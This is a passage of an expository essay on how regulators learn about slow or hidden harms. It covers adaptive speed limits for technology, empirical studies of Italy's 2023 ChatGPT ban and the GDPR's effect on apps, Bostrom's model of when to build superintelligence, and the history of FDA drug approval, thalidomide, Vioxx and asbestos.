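These models treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period carries no weight. The regulator then allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest, and testing has no role. This is too crude, because a company can usually end a trial with a thousand users even if it could never recall a model that millions had downloaded, and trials are most useful in such cases.

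### Learning by using and waiting together

Some harms become apparent only after both wide use and time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both. In the model, a firm can raise the level of a technology, meaning how far it has developed or deployed it, but can never lower it. Each increase in level may reveal new information, as may each year that passes.

Combining evidence from wide use with evidence from long use can still miss some harms. Suppose a million people have used a companion chatbot for a month, and a thousand people have used it for five years. If the chatbot does damage only when most of a community has relied on it for years, neither group will show this, nor will their combined results. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed at a given scale.

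In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm stands to gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or to suffer less if it turns out badly. The firm may also know more than the regulator, which cannot tell how much more. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows, is an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far the firm may raise the technology's level in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information.

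If a firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the cap keeps it from going further than the regulator would choose. Suppose instead that the firm has private evidence of danger and stops short of the cap. Because the firm is more eager to expand than society is, evidence bad enough to make it stop would also have been enough for society to choose to stop. The regulator therefore benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to extract it. Going slowly also preserves the option of staying at a low level if bad news arrives later, which is valuable because the level can never come down.

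Other policies can match this guarantee, for example by also rewarding the firm for reaching the cap. But a regulator who promised this reward would later want to withdraw it, because it discourages a firm with bad news from stopping early. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the best guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace.

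The proof doesn't establish what speed is safe. A regulator with no evidence of a latent harm will set the cap too high, and the firm will stop below the cap only if the firm itself has noticed signs of harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

### When the first clear sign is the loss

In each of these models, society can use at least some of what it learns. Even after the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors that have not adopted the technology can still choose not to. If a disaster destroyed everything, nobody could use what it revealed.

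Suppose a technology has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, and if it is dangerous, each year of use carries a 2 per cent chance of an irrecoverable loss, with no smaller accidents beforehand. Ten years of use without such a loss would lower the probability of danger only from 30 to 26 per cent. That is weak evidence of safety, and society can get it only by taking the risk it wants to measure. At the outset, the chance of an irrecoverable loss within those ten years is about 5.5 per cent.

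Even this calculation assumes that the technology stays the same. In Gans's model, the technology is no more dangerous in the second period than in the first, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's, a disaster is no more likely in later years. If AI systems become more capable each year, a decade without visible harm from weaker systems may be poor evidence about the next decade. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, partly because more powerful systems have since not caused significant harm. The strength of that argument depends on how likely a dangerous system was to cause visible harm by now.

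Computer scientists have met the same problem. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning methods with mathematical guarantees, like those for the apple game, assume that the learner can recover from any mistake, and essentially rely on trying everything. They study a learner whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe. These chances multiply, so a learner that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

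*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a follow-up on irreversible damage, sets a much stricter standard of success. A good apple taster could go on making mistakes as long as they became rarer, but here the learner's total excess risk over the whole series has to shrink towards zero as the series grows longer.

No learner can achieve this by trial and error alone, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, a learner must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, the learner can ask less and less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor. The guarantee depends on the mentor judging correctly what is safe, and no one may have the experience to do that for a new kind of AI system.

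## Measuring what a restriction cost: the Italian ChatGPT ban and Europe's privacy law

No one can observe what people would have done with a banned product, so economists look at similar countries without a ban. They have used such comparisons to estimate the losses from Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018.

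### How the comparison works

The usual method is *difference-in-differences*. Suppose Italian programmers finish 100 tasks a week before a ban and 90 during it. The ban may not be the whole cause, since work slows around Easter anyway. Over the same weeks, French programmers, who face no ban, go from 120 tasks to 114, a fall of 5 per cent. If Italian output would also have fallen by 5 per cent without the ban, to 95 tasks a week, then the ban accounts for the other 5 tasks, half of the total fall.

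The comparison assumes that French and Italian programmers' output would have moved in parallel without the ban, even if one group produced more than the other. Researchers can check whether it did so before the ban, but not whether it would have continued to, because they can't observe what would have happened in Italy without the ban. The comparison also assumes that the ban didn't affect French programmers. If they slowed down because their Italian colleagues had, the comparison would understate how much the ban reduced output.

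On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and its developer, OpenAI, blocked access from Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the ban came without warning and had nothing to do with ChatGPT's effect on the economy. If Italy had banned ChatGPT because programmers were already struggling with it, the effects of the ban would have been hard to separate from those of the earlier trouble.

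### Three answers about programmers

Three papers measure the ban's effect using timestamped records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported a sharp but brief loss. The same two economists replaced it with a larger paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which has a different result. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed even more programmers for longer and disagreed with the second paper.

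| Paper | Programmers | Compared with | Period of the ban studied | Result for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | 8,193 | Austria, France | First two business days | Chance of publishing finished software down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First four business days | No significant change in overall output; less experienced users produced more |
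| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Coding activity down 6.4%; newest users down 15.2% |

The first paper is dated 20 April, while the ban was still in force. Its abstract reports that output fell by around 50 per cent, but this refers to a single measure, the daily chance that a programmer publishes a *release*, a version of a program that other people can install. That chance was about 2.4 per cent, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Only about 960 of the Italians did, so the 50 per cent figure represents roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10 per cent to one of about 90 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the same people's total activity or in two broader measures of their output,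 and no significant change on any measure among programmers without a listed organisation. The fall in releases had disappeared by the third business day.

The main outcome in the second paper is whether a programmer produced anything on a given day. Italians as a whole were about as likely to do so as before. Among those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain peaked two days into the working week and then shrank. More experienced users closed fewer "issues", which are entries in a project's list of bugs and requests, though this result is barely statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

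Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. They cite an analysis of its answers to 517 programming questions, which found that 52 per cent of the answers were wrong and that readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also concede that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

Bonabi and colleagues counted how many projects, code updates and proposed changes each programmer produced per week. Italian programmers' activity fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. It fell most, by 15.2 per cent, among the newest quarter of users, and had not fully recovered in that group four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Italian programmers also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result was marginal, like the one about closed issues.

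Another of their findings is a reason for caution about the rest. Code reviews, bug reports and participation in discussions did not change significantly during the ban, but were 9.6 per cent above their pre-ban level in the month after it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the increase to ChatGPT freeing up programmers' time. But Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so access to it can't easily explain why they did more of this work afterwards than before. If something else could shift this measure by nearly 10 per cent, it could also have contributed to the 6.4 per cent fall in coding.

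### Why the answers differ

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short window of four days, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. But their own weekly figures count against this explanation, because one of the largest falls, 7.9 per cent, came in the first week of the ban, which includes those four days.

The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they use counts. It looked more promising because a count falls when a programmer makes six updates in a day instead of ten, while a measure of whether the programmer produced anything stays the same.

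The papers also use different cutoffs for experience. Someone who joined GitHub in 2018 is in the less experienced half in one paper and the intermediate group in the other. The results could both be right if the newest users depended on ChatGPT while those with a few years' experience were misled by it. However, Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change in output among intermediate users.

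Differences between countries' holidays may also matter. The other large weekly fall, 7.4 per cent, came in the last week of the ban, which included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The holiday fell on a Tuesday in 2023. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but that adjustment would miss Italians who took the Monday off to make a long weekend.

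Finally, part of the disagreement may be due to chance. The margin of error in the second paper runs from a loss of about 4 per cent to a gain of about 9, and the one for the first week in *Beyond Code* from a loss of 14 per cent to a loss of 2. An overall loss of 2 to 4 per cent would fit both, though the papers use different measures that may not be fully comparable. The results for beginners are much harder to reconcile, and the evidence doesn't settle whether the ban helped or hurt them.

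### A ban that people could evade

Many Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of "bridges", hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky think releases dipped for two days because people spent time looking for a way around the ban.

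When people evade a ban, the measured loss is smaller than it would be if everyone complied. If a third of ChatGPT's Italian users kept using it, and evading the ban took no effort, a measured loss of 6 per cent would imply a loss of 9 per cent under full compliance. The smaller figure is the right one for judging the ban Italy imposed, but it is too low for judging a ban that a government could enforce, or for estimating what ChatGPT was worth.

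To check whether evasion distorts their results, Bonabi and colleagues repeat their analysis using only the first week of the ban, when they assume few people had a VPN. But searches for VPNs surged that same week, so the check is weak.

Italians could also have switched to a different AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky write in their second paper that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy. But Bonabi and colleagues say that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, both after the ban, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard. That leaves GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in projects whether or not Copilot supported their programming languages, which suggests that few people switched to it.

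All these figures average over everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, which was four months old when the ban began. If one programmer in five relied on it, an average loss of 6.4 per cent would mean those users each lost about a third of their output. That is a large loss, but not impossible for a beginner.

### Share prices and other outcomes

Share prices might show a loss that output doesn't, because investors try to anticipate future costs. Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They classed companies in information or in professional, scientific and technical services as exposed to ChatGPT, which could do more of the work there. During the ban, exposed Italian companies lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for the corresponding gap among the matched companies. Smaller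 and younger companies did worse.

Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, so the 9 per cent figure does not measure what the ban cost Italy. Established companies may even have gained, if the ban held back smaller competitors.

A month without ChatGPT also can't account for a loss of that size. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.4 per cent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Either investors feared something longer-lasting, such as years of stricter AI rules, or the estimate reflects something other than the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because exposed shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. They also checked that these shares had not reacted similarly to bad news about Italy's public debt in August 2022. The fall may well reflect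 what investors expected from regulation, but those expectations could have been wrong.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version that a journal published two years later, concentrates on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't mention the 9 per cent. It compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who cover the same Italian company. This is a better comparison because both groups follow the same company and only one lost ChatGPT. During the ban, the analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer forecasts, and forecast accuracy fell.

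Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those in Germany and France, and concluded that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop computers. It is harder to judge whether travellers are better off with more reviews that a chatbot helped to write.

Private bans can provide further comparisons. By April 2023, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had prohibited AI-generated answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) uses those bans as a natural experiment. Studying 18 bans makes the results less sensitive to one country's holidays.

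People noticed the effects of the Italian ban quickly because they were already using ChatGPT when the government took it away. Programmers complained online within days, and by 4 April the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had said publicly that young people and companies needed it back. The first estimate of the ban's cost came within three weeks, much sooner than critics of regulation would predict.

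The ban could also have revealed harm from ChatGPT, and it did reveal some if the second paper is right about beginners. But it lasted only a month, which is too short to expose slow harms. None of the studies estimates the value of the ban's effect on privacy, so they can't establish whether the ban was an overregulation error.

### Valuing apps that nobody made

Critics of regulation worry more about products that never appear. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tried to measure that loss for the GDPR, which restricts how companies use personal data. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Around the time the law took effect, the number of apps on offer fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later. The rate of new releases fell by 47 per cent.

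NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the study, puts the combined market share of the apps that disappeared at about 3.3 per cent, so their loss mattered little to users. The larger concern is the apps that were never released, whose value Janßen and colleagues estimate without identifying individual apps.

The harm from losing new apps depends on whether developers can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Suppose 100 new apps normally appear each quarter and 5 become hits. If developers could foresee success, a law that raised their costs would stop only apps that were going to fail, and all 5 hits would still appear. If nobody could foresee it, a law that stopped 47 of the 100 apps would also stop two or three of the hits. In the Play Store, the number of new apps fell by 47 per cent, the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations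 fell by 40 per cent, and total use of each new generation of apps fell by 45 per cent. Because these falls are so similar, success seems to have been very hard to foresee.

The next step is to work out how much users miss an app when they can choose another. Janßen and colleagues estimate a number σ that would be 1 if any app were a perfect substitute for any other, and is lower when apps are harder to replace. In their model, to a rough approximation,

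value left to users = (share of apps left)^(1 − σ)

They put σ at 0.36, which means that if 53 per cent of apps are left, users keep about two thirds of the value. The full calculation removes 47 per cent of the apps on offer in 2017 at random, repeats this 500 times, and gives a loss of 32 per cent. This is a long-run figure, which applies once every app on offer dates from after the law.

The result is sensitive to both steps. If σ were 0.75, the loss would be about 13 per cent. If developers could foresee success even slightly, with a correlation of 0.12 between predicted and actual success, the loss would be 17.5 per cent. Janßen and colleagues calculate that assuming this slight foresight fits the figures for successful apps better than assuming none, so the 17.5 per cent estimate deserves at least as much attention as the loss of about a third that their abstract reports.

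They estimate the loss at about $29 per user per year, and the gain from apps asking for less private information at between $1 and $11. But they say they have little confidence in the dollar figure for the loss, because they lack a good way to estimate how users respond to price. Their measure of the gain covers only the number of sensitive permissions that apps request, which fell from 1.42 to 1.32 on average. It leaves out the law's other protections, such as the right to have one's data erased.

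The method also assumes that the missing apps would have resembled the ones that did appear. This is reasonable for games and flashlight apps, but it would undervalue a missing product unlike anything on the market. Critics of AI regulation have this kind of loss in mind when they talk about cures.

### Was it the law?

In *Response*, a critique from the University of Oxford, Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that Google removed many of the apps itself. Google began clearing out outdated apps in 2018, for the first time in the store's ten-year history, and had also improved its screening for clones and other poor-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although the law applied there too. Europe accounted for less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue.

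Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no unaffected group, because the GDPR covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. When they compared developers by country, 42 per cent of apps from the EU had disappeared within a year, against 38 to 50 per cent of apps from six countries outside it, including India and Japan. They take this as a sign of the law's global reach, but the same pattern would appear if the law had done nothing and Google had removed old apps everywhere.

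Other evidence is just as ambiguous. Apps that asked for sensitive information were nearly twice as likely to disappear in the quarter after the GDPR took effect. The law may explain this, but Kollnig and Binns note that Google was also removing apps that collected such information without a privacy policy.

The critique weakens the estimate of apps that disappeared much more than the estimate of apps that never arrived. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a clean-up at Google can't explain. The fall began before the law took effect. Developers may have anticipated the law, but the fall could also have had another cause.

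The most direct evidence comes from surveys. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in eleven said the new rules had led them not to launch an app they had already developed. A survey like this needs no comparison group and can identify products that were never launched. But it relies on developers' own accounts of their motives, and it misses people who had left the business or never started.

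The study appeared in May 2022, four years after the law took effect, and the critique followed that month. The equivalent wait for Italy's ChatGPT ban was three weeks. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a researcher has to wait for several generations of new apps before seeing that fewer apps are appearing. So the critics of regulation are right that the loss of unbuilt products is slow to show. After four years, economists had an estimate of that loss, but the real figure could be half as large, and the fall in app numbers behind it may have had another cause.

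### Measuring the effects of AI laws

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, should eventually provide a larger test, but its most demanding rules do not apply yet. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from the Act, explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover to August 2028. Compliance with these rules therefore hasn't yet produced mature evidence.

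The postponement could mislead anyone who later compares the months before and after December 2027. If companies behave as app developers seem to have done, some will drop projects well before the rules apply, and a simple comparison would count those losses as part of the baseline. If companies also build one version of a product for the whole world, as many did under the GDPR, there will be no unaffected country to compare with.

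Late releases may be easier to study. Google's Bard reached Europeans about four months after it was available elsewhere, and Anthropic's Claude more than a year after. During those delays, Europeans lacked a product that others had, much like Italians during the ban. Researchers have long made similar comparisons for medicines that one country approved before another. For AI products, they would first have to show that regulation caused the delay, since companies also launch late for commercial reasons.

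AI also changes so quickly that good measurements go out of date. *Beyond Code* describes how losing the ChatGPT of early 2023 harmed programmers, but it appeared two years after the ban. By the time it appeared, programmers were using far more capable systems, so a new ban would probably have harmed them more, and a legislator who relied on the 6.4 per cent figure would have underestimated the harm.

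### Counting the cost of a delay that nobody can observe

A worldwide delay in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would have no comparison group and would hold back something that has never existed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom still tries to estimate the harm such a delay would do. He considers only people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might cure.

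Round numbers show how such an argument works. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have L years if superintelligence went well. If it goes badly, with probability p, everyone dies at once. Building it gives people more expected years than never building it when

p < 1 − 40/L

People should accept a risk of up to 97 per cent if L is 1,400 years, and up to 33 per cent if L is 60 years.

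Delaying the technology is a different choice from never building it. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If L is very large, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today when that year's safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is lower if the risk is already high. Under many assumptions, the best policy in Bostrom's more elaborate models is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full use. Counting future generations would justify more caution, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a few years' delay.

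The calculation depends on L and on how much safer each year of waiting would make the technology. Economists could argue about σ using data on millions of apps, but nobody has comparable data on either of these numbers. A delay would give researchers a chance to learn how much safer waiting makes the technology, but they would learn almost nothing about L, so people who had delayed too long could go on believing that they had lost very little.

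## The historical record of drug approval and slow-acting hazards

Governments have delayed medicines for decades and kept good records, whereas there are no records of delaying a superintelligence because nobody has done it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell, so it can make both mistakes, by approving a harmful drug or by blocking or delaying a good one.

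### The argument that bad approvals correct themselves

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on the website FDAReview, illustrates the difference with a boy called Tommy. If a newly approved drug makes Tommy seriously ill, reporters film him in hospital, and people blame the company and the officials who approved it. If Tommy has a disease that a blocked drug would cure, his parents and doctor probably don't know that the drug exists. Approving a harmful drug is therefore "self-correcting", because it leads to complaints, legal penalties, lost reputations and medical reviews, none of which follow when a drug is wrongly blocked. Critics of the FDA call the people who die waiting for such drugs the "invisible graveyard".

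Drug officials hear more about mistaken approvals than about mistaken delays or refusals. Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the FDA's commissioner could not find a single congressional hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

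But people can blame officials only after somebody has worked out that the drug caused the illness. The story about Tommy assumes that somebody already has.

### How Americans found out about the drugs they lacked

Until 1962, an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it after sixty days unless the FDA objected. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had injured thousands of babies abroad, Congress also required proof from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The paperwork had been growing for years. Seidman reports that one company submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The number of new active substances that reached the American market fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71.

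The fall doesn't prove that patients lost anything, since the missing drugs might have been useless. To find out, William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, which had similar medical standards and a more permissive regulator. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, drugs introduced in both countries between 1962 and 1965, before the new law took full effect, reached the United States six months earlier on average. But Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States.

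Wardell then examined whether the missing drugs were any good, and medical studies suggested that most of them were. British doctors considered them important, but most American doctors had never heard of them, as we would expect from the story about Tommy. Britain had more adverse reactions to new drugs, but Wardell judged this harm small and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

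In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the net cost of the 1962 law to consumers. Seidman explains that if companies had been selling useless drugs on false claims before 1962, doctors would have prescribed each new drug eagerly at first and less often once they found that it didn't work. Peltzman therefore compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. There was little difference, so he inferred that doctors had wasted little on useless drugs, and that the law saved consumers only about $100 million a year. He also found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 than before. He put the annual loss from fewer drugs and less information at $300–400 million, and the loss from weaker competition at about $50 million. Subtracting the savings leaves a net loss of $250–350 million a year. Peltzman likened this to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all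 prescriptions, according to the blog Healthcare Economist.

The $100 million figure depends on doctors discovering within four years that a drug is useless. If they can't, demand for a useless drug holds up as well as demand for a good one, and the method detects little waste. Seidman remarks that doctors generally learn little from experience unless they run large controlled experiments. So Peltzman's evidence for the hidden cost of blocking drugs relies partly on the assumption that doctors can recognize worthless drugs by using them.

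Peltzman also compared rare disasters with delayed breakthroughs. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reported his estimates that delaying a major advance such as streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, while preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing would be worth about $100 million. On those figures, the extra testing pays only if it prevents more than ten disasters for every such advance it delays. Seidman calls this comparison highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters or breakthroughs to expect.

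At Senate hearings in early 1973, FDA officials replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked, or admit that he had no case. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate included drugs nobody could name because nobody had developed them. He did mention two beta-blockers, practolol and oxprenolol, heart drugs that some patients with asthma or heart failure could take when they could not take the American equivalent.

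*Testing times*, a history of the practolol episode, describes it as the first British drug disaster since thalidomide. Researchers had to stop a trial on 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks because practolol was causing serious damage to the eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Yet the trial also found fewer deaths among the patients who took it. Even when critics can name a drug that patients can't get, it may take years to learn whether people were better off without it.

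Estimates of deaths from delayed approval are weak too. Econlib cites a calculation by Wardell that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives because the FDA approved a safer one, nitrazepam, five years after Britain did. Wardell also estimated that the late arrival of a beta-blocker caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), call that claim plausible but say that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no later study confirming or refuting it.

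The comparison with Britain had an effect. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had been able to block them. The agency's managers came to accept that there was a lag and began removing bottlenecks in 1970. By 1974, Wardell was telling Congress that the FDA had improved markedly.

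However, *The drug lag*, a later update of the comparison, found that new drugs still reached Americans an average of 1.9 years later than Britons in both 1978–82 and 1983–87. Peltzman's influence took even longer to show. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) sees it clearly in the easing of rules for generic drugs in 2017 and the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020.

### Why AIDS patients were different

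AIDS patients in the 1980s could tell without economic analysis that they were missing out on drugs that might help. They knew that their disease was fatal and had hardly any treatment, and they knew which drugs were in trials. Many of them also knew one another. In October 1988, activists besieged the FDA's headquarters. *The FDA's Dr. Nos* (Cohrssen and Miller, 2016) describes the national committee that Vice President George H. W. Bush set up to review the approval of cancer and AIDS drugs. Patients told the committee that they would accept a greater risk. FDA officials resisted its recommendations, and Cohrssen and Miller complain that several remain unimplemented.

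Rules adopted in 1992 and 1997 let companies show that a drug worked by using "surrogate markers", such as a blood test, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer. A 1992 law also charged companies a fee for each application, which helped the FDA hire 600 more reviewers. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that this law and its successors were worth $5–19 billion to consumers.

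*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* treats AIDS as a rare exception, and it probably is. When a heart patient died for lack of a beta-blocker, the death looked like any of the hundreds of thousands of other fatal heart attacks each year, and the family had no reason to suspect the FDA. The contrast with AIDS patients suggests that a blocked product attracts attention when the people who need it know about it and can recognise their loss. The attention a harmful product attracts likewise depends on whether the people it harms can recognise the cause.

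### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it. Their babies were born with missing or severely shortened limbs because of the drug, an injury normally so rare that a few doctors could spot the increase from cases in their own clinics. The manufacturer withdrew it there in November 1961. By then it had injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide.

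The United States largely escaped the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, judged the testing inadequate and refused to approve the drug. Even so, the company seeking approval had given 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors for experimental use. About 20,000 patients took them, and Seidman reports ten injured babies.

Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it worldwide in September 2004. Merck had been testing whether it helped patients with colon polyps, and found that those taking it had twice as many heart attacks and strokes as the control group. According to Carpenter and Ting, an FDA epidemiologist wrote a controversial memorandum that blamed Vioxx for 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003.

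Ordinary medical practice was a poor way to detect that an arthritis drug doubled the risk of a heart attack. If a doctor prescribed the drug to 50 patients whose normal risk was 1 per cent a year, the doctor would expect one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, and each would look like any other heart attack in an older person with arthritis. In a trial with 2,500 people in each group, there would be about 50 heart attacks in a year among those taking the drug and 25 among the others, a difference unlikely to be a coincidence.

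National statistics can miss the harm as well. Imagine two drugs, each with a million users and 100 victims a year. One causes a birth defect that would normally occur 10 times a year among the users' children, so the total rises to 110 and doctors are alarmed. The other causes heart attacks. Its users would normally have 10,000 a year, so the total rises to 10,100, but chance could easily move it by 100 in either direction.

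Detection took only about a year longer for Vioxx than for thalidomide, and medicine had better methods by 1999, so the two lags alone are weak evidence. How people found the harm is stronger evidence. Doctors noticed thalidomide's effects because the injuries were so strange, but only a controlled trial, which Merck was running for another purpose, settled the question about Vioxx. Without such a trial, Vioxx might have stayed on sale for many more years, because deaths from an approved drug can go unnoticed, just as deaths from a delayed approval can.

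### The drugs that companies never submit

Most drugs never reach the FDA for a decision. Carpenter and Ting collected records of 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on people. The companies submitted only 2,789, or one in six, and abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved. Many of the unsubmitted drugs presumably didn't work. Others may have been good drugs whose makers expected a refusal or couldn't afford another trial.

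The number of rejections is a poor measure of how much the FDA blocks. Suppose companies submit 100 drugs a year and the agency rejects 20. It then demands twice as much evidence, and companies with weaker evidence stop applying. They submit 50 drugs, and the agency rejects 5. The rejection rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per cent, so the agency looks more lenient, but the number of approved drugs has fallen from 80 to 45.

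Companies' choices also affect which harmful drugs the regulator approves. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. The company can submit the drug, run another trial whose result everyone will see, or give up. Trials are a heavier burden for a small company. If it applies early, the regulator suspects that it is avoiding a trial the drug would fail, so it rejects more of the company's drugs, including good ones. If it applies after many trials, the regulator reasons that only a company with a good drug would have paid for them, so it approves more of the company's drugs, including some bad ones.

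The model therefore predicts that bad approvals will be more common for large companies than for small ones when drugs have short development times, and less common when development times are long. Carpenter and Ting found signs of both patterns among 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, half of which later needed serious changes to their labels. But the evidence for the pattern in short development times is thin, because the result is statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

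They did not attempt a similar test for wrongly rejected drugs. The FDA eventually approves most drugs that succeed abroad, so few of them stay banned in America. To identify a drug that every country had wrongly rejected, researchers would need information that the regulators lacked. Researchers can therefore estimate the harm done by delaying a drug, as Wardell did, but hardly the harm done by never approving it.

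### Asbestos

With drugs, somebody at least knows who took what and when. Asbestos, a mineral fibre used for insulation and fireproofing, can take decades to kill. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos* (2001), trace how people learned about the three main diseases the fibre causes.

| Disease | Typical time to develop | Early warning | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) | 10 years or more of exposure | 1898 | 1930: found in 66% of British workers with 20 years' service |
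| Lung cancer | 20–25 years after first exposure | 1930s | 1955: ten times the normal risk after 20 years' exposure |
| Mesothelioma (cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen) | About 40 years after first exposure | 1940s | 1960: 45 of 47 South African patients had known exposure |

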